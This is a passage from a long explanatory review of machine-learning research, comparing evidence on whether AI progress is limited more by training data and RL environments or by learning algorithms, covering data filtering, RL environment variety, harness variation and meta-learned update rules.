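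A missing algorithm may also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues worry that a small group could discover a better method and discard it if its advantage appears only in runs costing $100,000. But Allen-Zhu's work suggests that small experiments can reveal large-scale gains if the tests are good enough. He first found the benefit of Canon layers using artificial puzzles and networks of under 100 million weights, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run.

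The choice of training text still matters in large networks. Allen-Zhu cites tests in which Nvidia trained networks of 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens from different collections. Networks trained on Nvidia's own collection, Nemotron-CC, scored 3 points higher than those trained on one well-filtered alternative and 7 points higher than those trained on another. Canon layers added 0.8 points at the same size, though on a different set of tests. Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's with the same text and compute, which he attributes to careful tuning. Tuning can thus raise scores nearly as much as a new text collection. If a study tunes one model better than another, the difference in their scores could easily be attributed to the wrong cause.

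Filtering, the kind of data improvement that Patel and Han mostly tested, seems to become less useful with more compute. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the researchers ranked web pages by how well they suited a set of target tests and looked for the best share to keep. For one pool of web text, their fitted rule is:

best share to keep, in percent = 0.006 × C^0.14

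This gives a best share of about 3% at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 10% at 10²³ FLOP. For another pool, the best share rises faster, to 30% at 10²³ FLOP. A small network has limited capacity, so it has to be trained on the most useful pages, while a large one can learn from a wider range.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained networks on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, for as many passes as helped. Most of the filters improved networks with 15 million weights, but networks with 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, given enough training. When the researchers added pages with the words in random order, the larger networks usually reached a lower loss than they did without them. Even with its words shuffled, a page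 containing "France" and "Paris" still indicates that the two are related.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so those networks trained on the same text many times, which exaggerates the data shortage that any laboratory faces today. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that using the entire 240-trillion-token archive unfiltered could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, at least a thousand times the compute of current training runs. Filters still help, but their contribution should shrink as compute grows, so it is risky to apply Patel and Han's factor of 12 to the largest models.

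### How much text is left

Better filters don't create new text. Patel and Han note that most of their collections are different selections from the same archive, so developers have been drawing on a fixed stock. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet, but a strict filter keeps only about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion in their archive. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, a network with a trillion weights should be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, and four passes over 3.8 trillion tokens provide about 15 trillion, short of the 20 trillion needed. Developers often use even more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller network trained on more text is cheaper to run.

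One of Millidge's readers expected the supply to run out between 2028 and 2031. Another thought the date hardly mattered because laboratories had already switched to making their own data. The public evidence for the second view is encouraging but limited. Nemotron-CC, which includes some web pages rewritten by language models, beat two collections of filtered pages in their original wording. But Nemotron-CC also uses a different filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Rewriting may work because seeing a fact in several phrasings helps a network learn it, but rewriting can't supply facts that neither the original page nor the rewriting model contains. One of the questions Patel and Han would most like someone to test is whether a small amount of excellent text is better used by generating variations of it or by training on it several times.

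A better training method could also get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to train when compute is unlimited but text is fixed. With standard methods, extra passes over the text and larger networks eventually cause the model to memorise the text and do worse on anything new. When they penalised large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, the loss on new text kept falling as the networks grew. This is an algorithmic solution to a shortage of data, and it needs more compute to work.

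More text of the same kind may not be enough. Allen-Zhu told his models the birth years of three people, then told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. Even after training on a trillion tokens, no model reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers answered about half of the questions correctly, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this kind of reasoning early in pretraining. That might well work, but a person who can read doesn't need special practice to answer the question, so the failure is as much a sign of a weak learning algorithm as of missing data.

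## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the environments or the algorithm

Patel and Han left RL out of their grid. Several groups have now run RL experiments that change either the practice problems or the learning rule while keeping the other fixed, mostly with small open models.

### One round of training

Most recent methods are variants of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematics. A round starts like the simple rule in the bug-repair example, by comparing each attempt's score with the group's average, and then continues roughly like this:

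1. The training software divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, to get the attempt's *advantage*. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
2. The optimiser makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A wrong turn in an attempt that succeeded anyway gets the same boost as the step that solved the problem.
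3. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the attempt, the software stops pushing it further, because one lucky batch could otherwise do lasting damage.

The model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts don't all get the same score is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is almost 100% for a problem the model solves half the time, 15% for one it solves either 1% or 99% of the time, and under 2% for one it solves 0.1% of the time.

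The difficulty of a problem matters as much as its subject, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 3,036 programming problems of a single difficulty. Models trained on easy problems improved quickly, partly by overfitting to simple questions. Those trained on hard problems improved slowly because they rarely earned a reward. Those trained on medium problems did as well overall as those trained on easy ones, or better, and did best on the harder test questions.

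Another experiment used chains of problems, each made up of an easy, a medium and a hard version of the same task. Training on whole chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard versions, but barely changed its scores on outside tests.

### More levels and more kinds of problem

The best-known early evidence that variety matters comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For each game, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, keeping the total amount of play the same, and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but badly on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

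In another test, the agents always played the levels in the same order and had to finish one before they could see the next. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This fits Ngo's warning that training tends to find narrow tricks when those are enough. But each agent played only one game, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms, Procgen shows the value of more tasks rather than more worlds.

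Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, did the corresponding experiment with language models and different kinds of problem. They wrote 400 environments by hand. Each has a template for the question, a program that generates problems at a chosen level of difficulty, and a program that checks the answer. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers, and longer lists make the problem harder. In another, a program differentiates a function and the model has to find the original. The model has to reason its way to the answer without running code, whereas the checker can run any program. Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding one, as in Sudoku.

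These environments are simpler than the code repositories and office programs that AI labs buy. The model receives one question and gives one answer, so it never takes an action and then responds to the result.

Every environment starts at its easiest level. Once the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current top level, the software adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones. When the researchers fixed the difficulty of the sorting problems instead, the model soon stopped learning from a narrow, easy range, and with a wide range it wasted many attempts on problems of the wrong difficulty. One fixed range would not suit every environment either, because after 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top level ranged from 0 to 12.

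For the main test, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments at random and drew 50 problems from each. They trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the other environments. Each set contained all the smaller ones, and the algorithm and training set-up stayed the same. All four models did better on the 50 unseen environments as the number of training environments grew.

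The control in this experiment was a model trained on a single environment. One environment can generate unlimited problems of rising difficulty, so this model never ran out of new questions. More questions of the same kind were therefore not enough, and the improvement came from the variety of environments.

Some of the improvement could come from closer matches between the training and test environments rather than a better general ability to reason. The test environments came from the same collection of 400, so a model that has practised on 256 of them is more likely to have met something similar to each test. In that case, adding environments would still help to cover a known range of skills, but there would be less reason to expect that enough practice will produce a general learner.

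Results on outside tests reduce this doubt somewhat. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-weight model that another group had trained with RL on 136,000 problems for over 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), until it had almost stopped improving. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more GPU-hours raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original problems instead for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49 points.

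This comparison doesn't isolate variety as well as the main test does. The model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems, so any good new set might have helped. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty. A second comparison is fairer in one way, because it started from a model with no previous RL on reasoning. After the same number of steps, training on the 400 environments gave scores about 2 points higher on average than training on a collection of 103,000 mathematics problems, with similar results on competition mathematics. Building the mathematics collection had cost about $138,000 and used 127,000 GPU-hours.

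Sancaktar and colleagues found a benefit from mixing as few as four environments, all about computer programs. In the first, the model writes a function that fits some examples. In the others, it works out which input produced a given output, predicts the output for a given input, or finds an input that makes a test fail. A language model wrote the problems. Training on 5,000 problems from each environment gave better results on mathematics tests than training on 20,000 from the first alone. On new programming problems, the model trained on the mixture did slightly worse with one try and better with ten.

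A different 8-billion-weight model also did better on mathematics after training on this mixture than after training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Increasing the contest problems to 81,000 brought little further gain, which is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that more of the same helps little. With only four environments, though, it's hard to tell whether the mixture helped because of its variety or its content. Predicting a program's output means working through it step by step, which may simply be good practice for mathematics.

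### Where practice in one world fails in another

The evidence is much less encouraging when a model has to act over many steps. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five environments that run entirely in text. WebShop is an online store, SearchQA answers questions with a search engine, TextCraft is about crafting items in the game Minecraft, AlfWorld is a set of household chores, and BabyAI is a grid of rooms to move around in. They trained a separate copy of a model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. For the model with 7 billion weights, the average scores were:

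| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 29 | 31 | 34 | 27 | 67 |
| WebShop | 87 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 79 |
| SearchQA | 47 | 46 | 35 | 17 | 80 |
| TextCraft | 38 | 32 | 81 | 32 | 78 |
| AlfWorld | 34 | 30 | 36 | 92 | 73 |
| BabyAI | 10 | 29 | 39 | 28 | 89 |

On average, a copy gained about 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Five of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments fell. The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, perhaps because the trained model had learned to search for the key details, whereas the original model pasted the whole request into the store's search bar.

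The worst case was training in BabyAI, which cut the model's WebShop score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. This is less convincing as a full explanation because the same training raised the WebShop score of their smaller model, with 3 billion weights, from 15 to 28. The smaller model's AlfWorld score fell from 13 to 4.5.

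Transfer within one environment was much stronger. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17 to 78. Zhang and colleagues predicted roughly this pattern for training that adds new tasks without adding new environments.

Like Xi and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues found that training in a single environment did little for performance in unseen ones. Xi and colleagues had only five environments, too few to show what happens after training in hundreds. They found that models could learn one environment after another without losing much of what they had learned earlier. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of a copy trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score stayed at 86. A laboratory could therefore keep adding environments to a model's training, although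 training in BabyAI still lowered WebShop scores even when it came second.

The failures can also support the view that an algorithm is missing. A person who spends a month using a program that lists every option doesn't forget how to use one that has no list. A better algorithm might need far fewer environments because it would learn something more general from each.

### The same problems with different algorithms

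Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, kept the problems fixed and changed the training method. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Another 1,000 problems from the same collection served as the test. For each method, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

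R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the starting share.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B is how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a ceiling (A) of 60%, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. It reaches 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 4,000 and 58% after 8,000. Doubling the compute again adds just over one point. A method with a higher A eventually scores higher, even if it starts slowly, while changing B or C_mid only affects how soon the model gets close to its ceiling.

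Some changes raised the ceiling. In the standard method, a token whose probability has moved too far stops contributing to the update. CISPO, an alternative, keeps such tokens in the update but limits their weight, and it reached a much higher ceiling. Training with larger batches or longer attempts improved results more slowly at first but ended at a higher level. A larger model surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

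The most surprising change was to numerical precision. One group of chips generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and small rounding differences give the two groups different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This large gain came from fixing a rounding problem, so not every algorithmic improvement is a new idea about learning.

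Other changes mainly affected speed. One was to send updated weights to the chips that write the attempts before those attempts were finished. This left fewer chips idle, so the model approached nearly the same ceiling sooner. Three ways of scaling the advantages gave similar results.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling as the full recipe (repeated runs of the full recipe gave a margin of error of 0.02). Even going back to the older loss barely changed the ceiling, but it reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. So a change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may only speed up a strong one. Multiplying the separate gains would exaggerate the total, as it did in the pretraining experiments. The precision fix hardly mattered in the full recipe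 for the 8-billion-weight model, but it helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model.

The curves predicted longer runs well. One fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. But each ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether new problems or a very different algorithm would raise it. All the methods compared are closely related, and none resembles the brain-like learner that Byrnes has in mind.

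The held-out test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and Khatri and colleagues leave open the question of wider generalisation. In their experiments with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so gains on the held-out problems may not carry over to other tests.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecast in other subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model that practised only mathematics kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no clear sign of a ceiling. One that practised mathematics and some programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming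 and planning. A fitted ceiling is therefore most useful for the skill the model is practising, and even then it may be hard to identify before the curve starts to level off.

### New abilities or old ones used more often

A higher success rate can mean that the model has learned something new or that it more often chooses a method it already had. Yao thinks that RL activates what pretraining put there, in which case new environments can't supply an ability that is missing altogether. Researchers try to find out by giving the model many attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one try, the chance of solving it at least once in N tries is:

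Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try rises from about 20% to 45%. Given 1,024 tries at each problem, the model would almost certainly have solved both before RL, but now it can solve only the first.

Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern often, especially in mathematics, where RL raised the score with one try and lowered it with 1,024 tries. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised both scores for a 14-billion-weight model, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

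They also compared the strategies in the model's answers to 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier answers had used. On one programming question, every earlier answer compared every pair directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster search.

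That doesn't prove a new ability, because 16 answers are too few to show everything a model can do. A strategy that it uses once in a hundred answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often the model picks each existing strategy. Their evidence is compatible with Yao's view but doesn't establish it. The gain would matter even if RL only made existing strategies more frequent, because a model that finds the right method once in a thousand tries isn't much use.

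### The same tasks in different harnesses

Researchers can also add variety by changing the harness, without writing new tasks. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of five parts of the harness: the instructions, the tools, the feedback the model sees, the handling of its history and the required working procedure. These combine into 243 harnesses. They trained models with 4 and 30 billion weights on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared equally often. They tested the models on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, which the models hadn't used in training.

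This experiment keeps the tasks and graders the same but changes what the model observes and which actions it can take. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, changing either one makes a new environment, so this experiment also varies the environment.

Training in 18 harnesses instead of one raised average scores on the unseen combinations by 3.6 to 9.8 points. On one set of office-style tasks, the larger model's score fell by only 0.19 points in the original harness, while it rose by 10.5 on unseen combinations and by 3.6 in Claude Code. Training in a single harness sometimes made a model slightly worse in Claude Code than it had been before any RL.

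With the same training budget, training on a balanced set of 18 harnesses gave better results than training on all 243, even though the full set included the ones in the test. One likely reason is that the budget of about 4,800 groups of attempts allowed about 270 per harness in the smaller set but only 20 in the full set. The balanced set also did better than 18 harnesses chosen at random, so a collection of environments can't be judged by its size alone.

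Bai and colleagues ran the experiment with two algorithms, GRPO and an older one called PPO, so their results form a small version of the grid that Patel and Han used for pretraining. The scores are averages over three sets of tasks, in both the unseen combinations and Claude Code:

| Model | Algorithm | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | GRPO | 29.8 | 39.0 |
| 4 billion weights | PPO | 33.9 | 36.9 |
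| 30 billion weights | GRPO | 37.3 | 42.8 |
| 30 billion weights | PPO | 36.3 | 41.9 |

Variety added 3.0 to 9.2 points, and changing the algorithm made a difference of 0.9 to 4.1 points. In the smaller model, PPO was better with one harness and GRPO with 18, so choosing between them by testing in a single harness would have led to the wrong algorithm for varied training. The comparison of algorithms isn't perfectly controlled, because GRPO made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step and PPO made one attempt at each of 128. It also doesn't cover algorithms that differ from PPO and GRPO more than those two differ from each other.

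### From small open models to frontier systems

Nearly all these models are small, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and many belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. They also received little RL training. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for one of its early reasoning models, about 90 times as much as Zeng and colleagues used for their main run. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between two successive OpenAI reasoning models.

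The same training can help or harm a model's performance on other tasks, depending on the starting model. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The two models that Xi and colleagues trained in BabyAI showed the same pattern, even though they came from the same family. Transfer scores from small models are therefore not a reliable basis for predicting which environments will help or harm a frontier system.

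Larger models might transfer more. Cobbe and colleagues found that bigger networks did much better on new game levels, and Khatri and colleagues found that greater size improved results on outside tests. But Xi and colleagues measured almost the same average gain in unfamiliar environments with 3 billion weights (3.3 points) as with 7 billion (3.4 points). That range is too narrow to show whether models many times larger would transfer more.

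Two findings are more likely to carry over. A group of equal scores gives no training signal because of how the update is calculated, so this applies to a model of any size that trains this way. A stronger model will need harder problems. The benefit of variety has appeared with several model families, with puzzles, programs and harnesses, and with more than one algorithm, so it is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

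It is harder to say how much more variety would help a frontier model. Going from one environment to 256 is a much bigger change than adding another 256 to the large collections laboratories already have. If each addition helps less than the last, a frontier laboratory could get only a small part of the gain these experiments report. On the other hand, most of the 400 environments Zeng and colleagues built are short puzzles, while the gap Xi and colleagues found is in long tasks with unfamiliar rules. Training one model in hundreds of environments with such long tasks, using two very different algorithms, would be a much better test of whether AI is held back more by its algorithms or its environments.

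## Experiments in which varied tasks produce a learning algorithm

In *meta-learning*, a computer searches for a learning algorithm by trying out rules on many tasks and keeping the changes that help. If this finds general rules whenever the tasks are varied enough, a missing algorithm may be the result of missing environments. Algorithms and environments may therefore not be separate inputs.

Some researchers train a network that computes weight updates for other networks. Others train one network on so many tasks that it starts to learn new ones in context.

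### An update rule learned from games

People wrote the formula that GRPO uses to turn scores into weight changes. DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) replaces the formula with a neural network called the *meta-network*. There is some reason to think a search could beat human design. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RL often borrows its algorithms from other kinds of machine learning, and that they don't suit it especially well.

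Discovery works roughly like this:

1. A large population of agents plays many games, with each agent in its own copy of one game. An agent outputs a probability for each action, plus a long list of other numbers that have no fixed meaning.
2. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and returns a target for every output.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first targets teach the agent nothing useful.
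4. After some updates, the software measures how much reward the agents earn. It then works backwards through the updates to calculate how that reward would change if each weight in the meta-network were slightly different. The result is the *meta-gradient*, and it gives the direction in which to adjust the meta-network.
5. Fresh agents replace those that have reached the end of their set lifetimes, and the cycle repeats.

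A rule with one adjustable number, η, illustrates the meta-gradient. An agent starts with a 50% chance of pulling each of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever always gives 0. After a rewarded pull, the rule sets a target probability of 0.5 + η for that lever, and the agent moves its probability halfway to the target. Its chance of pulling left is then 0.5 + η/2, which is also its expected reward on the next pull. Raising η by 0.1 raises that expected reward by 0.05, so the search follows the meta-gradient and increases η.

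Now suppose the left lever pays 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With a high η, the agent would soon fix on whichever lever happened to pay first, so a smaller value works better over a long game. A rule discovered only in games without luck would make the agent settle on a lever too early in games with luck. The kind of learner that discovery produces therefore depends on the environments used.

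A hand-designed algorithm would give each of the agent's extra outputs a set purpose, such as estimating future reward. DiscoRL's agents developed their own uses for these outputs. Oh and colleagues found that some outputs predicted large upcoming rewards, and others predicted how varied the agent's future actions would be.

The researchers discovered a learning rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and tested it on two collections that were not used to discover it, Procgen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set and discovered a new rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three games that were not used to discover either one: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

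The rules worked in games that weren't used to discover them, including ones with very different controls and displays, and matched or beat leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. Oh and colleagues also report that the discovered rules get stronger as the training games become more numerous, varied and difficult. This is good evidence that environments can yield a better algorithm. But the step from Disco57 to Disco103 changed the number, variety and difficulty of the games at once, so we can't tell whether adding 46 games of the same kind would have helped as much.

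Discovering a rule takes a lot of experience and computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a much smaller follow-up, calculates that finding Disco57 took about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or 34 billion in total. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. Once a rule exists, anyone can use it to train a new agent without repeating the discovery.

### Which tasks make a rule general

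*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that could find an update rule in toy tasks that also worked in Atari games. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) kept that method and varied the tasks, using small grid levels with walls and objects. It tested each rule on simplified Atari games. Increasing the number of randomly generated levels gave better rules, but five levels that people had designed to involve luck and delayed rewards gave a better rule than 64 random ones.

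This partly supports Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, since particular features of an environment mattered more than the number of environments. However, Jackson and colleagues also found a way to pick useful levels automatically. They scored each level by its *algorithmic regret*:

regret = V(A) − V(η)

V(A) is the final reward of an agent that trains on the level with a standard hand-designed algorithm, and V(η) is the final reward of an agent that trains with the learned rule. If the standard agent earns 0.9 in a maze and the agent with the learned rule earns 0.3, the regret is 0.6 and the maze is worth practising. If both agents fail the maze, the regret is zero. Training on high-regret levels gave better rules than training on the same number of random or hand-designed levels. When regret guided the choice of levels throughout training, the new rule beat the old method's rule on 39 Atari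 games and lost on 17. Both rules were still worse than the best hand-designed algorithms.

The score has a drawback for finding fundamentally new algorithms, because it favours levels on which an existing algorithm already does well. A level that only an undiscovered algorithm could solve would get a low score. Jackson and colleagues tried measuring regret against a perfect player instead, but this produced worse rules, possibly because it picked levels that were artificially hard.

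Gaspard tested whether environments need a human theme. In each of his games, one random network determines how the state changes after an action, another sets the preferred action for each state, and a third scores the outcome. He selected 16 games in which a standard algorithm could beat simple repeated patterns of actions, then ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on them for 225 million steps, less than 1% of the steps needed for Disco57.

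The resulting rule beat its untrained, randomly initialized version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. It did much better on familiar kinds of games. On four new games from the same random generator, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a hand-designed algorithm. On the six human-designed games, it closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between its untrained version and DQN. These results come from a single discovery run, and another might turn out quite differently. Gaspard can't tell whether the shortfall comes from too little variety or too little training. His random games last only 128 steps and give a reward at every step, whereas in Acrobot, one of the human-designed games, an agent has to build up momentum before it achieves anything.

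Disco103 itself did worse than DQN on four of those six games. The test used much smaller networks and much shorter training than DeepMind used to discover the rule, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results. But it suggests that how well a discovered rule works can depend on the kind of agent used to discover it, as well as on the games.

Disco103 was trained only on games with a single learner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used the rule to train agents whose partners were also learning. In a short navigation exercise, the pair's score rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li put the trained agent back with the untrained version of its partner, it scored 0.12 lower than before training, so it had apparently learned little that it could use with other partners.

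With eight times as much navigation training, pairs using the Disco103 update rule overtook pairs using MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO agents scored 3.0, down from 18.5 with their own partners. The two systems also differ in network design and in how they reuse past play, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference.

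### When a network starts to learn in context

An update rule can also emerge inside a network whose weights no longer change. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough to have a known best answer.

In a one-dimensional version, each task has a hidden number w, and each example is a pair (x, y) in which y equals w × x plus a little noise. Suppose a network is trained on only two tasks, w = −1 and w = 2, and then tested on a new one, w = 1. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), followed by x = 3, for which the correct y is 3.

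One strategy is to assume that the task must be one of the familiar ones, and to weight each known w by how well it fits:

weight of w ∝ exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the experiments. The squared errors add up to 20 for w = −1 and to 5 for w = 2, so the weights are in the ratio e^(−40) to e^(−10). Almost all the weight is on w = 2, and the network outputs 6. More examples of the new task would only increase the share of the weight on w = 2.

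The other strategy is *ridge regression*, a textbook method that works for any w:

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 5 / 5.25 ≈ 0.95

This gives an answer of about 2.9, and the estimate improves with every example.

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with eight hidden numbers and up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 practice tasks, the networks behaved as if every prompt came from one of those tasks. As the number of tasks grew, their answers moved closer to those of ridge regression. Longer training on the same tasks pushed the network back towards the memorised ones when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, but made it better at tasks it had never seen when the number was above that threshold.

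This is surprising because the network could have achieved a lower training loss by memorising. The result counts against Ngo's worry about narrow tricks. The threshold also rose slowly, roughly doubling each time the number of hidden numbers doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. If harder kinds of learning behaved the same way, developers would need far fewer environments than there are situations to prepare for.

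The experiment also bears on the earlier question of whether examples in a prompt teach a language model anything new or only activate what it already knows. Both can happen in the same architecture, depending on how varied its training was. But nobody has a good way to count the tasks in a body of text, so we can't use the regression threshold to determine which of the two a language model is doing.

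Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had found a similar change with pictures in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made new tasks by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels. In one task, a scrambled 3 might have the label 7. The network saw a series of pictures with their labels and had to label the next one.

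With few tasks, the network memorised them all and got no better as the series went on. With more, it used the first examples to recognise which familiar task it was in. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn scramblings it had never seen, and even pictures from other collections. After practising only on digits, it was accurate this often on the hundredth picture, where guessing would give about 10%:

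| Method | New scrambled digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74% | 62% | 53% | 19% |
| LSTM | 25% | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| Network with a hand-built symmetry | 79% | 68% | 55% | 24% |
| Ordinary training, one update per picture | 70% | 51% | 38% | 15% |

The transformer learned faster from these few examples than ordinary training did, so practice on varied tasks had produced a useful algorithm. The LSTM did much worse after the same practice. Kirsch and colleagues found that the most important factor was how much a network could hold in memory while it worked through the examples, and its number of weights mattered less. Varied tasks were therefore enough only in a suitable architecture.

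Better algorithms designed by people can also partly make up for a shortage of tasks. The network in the third row has a built-in symmetry, so it didn't have to learn that the order of the pixels and labels is arbitrary. Kirsch and colleagues say that such structure drastically reduces the number of tasks needed. Raventós and colleagues lowered their threshold by penalising large weights more strongly, though this reduced accuracy somewhat.

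Training on many tasks can also get stuck. In one of Kirsch and colleagues' runs, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. This flat stretch grew longer as they added tasks, and some networks had not got past it when training ended. This resembles one of Ngo's hard paths, but the researchers eliminated the flat stretch simply by using the same label order in part of every batch. The network could then memorise something easy first, and general learning followed.

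### Adapting to new simulated worlds

In the regression and scrambled-digit experiments, the model is given its examples and doesn't need to explore. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA that must act to get the information it needs. Its world, XLand, is a three-dimensional space with objects and hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may disappear and be replaced by a purple cube. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, changing such a rule creates a new environment, so AdA's training varied the environments as well as the tasks.

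AdA gets several tries at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory when the world resets between tries. Nobody programmed it to experiment. RL favoured exploring first because later tries earned more reward when early ones revealed something useful. After training, with its weights fixed, AdA improved with further tries on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 tasks written by people, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

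AdA learned quickly only after a main training run of 100 billion steps, equal to more than a century of continuous play. A model can therefore be very inefficient in training and still learn efficiently afterwards, which fits the picture of evolution as a slow outer process that produces a fast learner. The result also gives some support to the view that continual learning will grow out of in-context learning, at least for tasks that take minutes.

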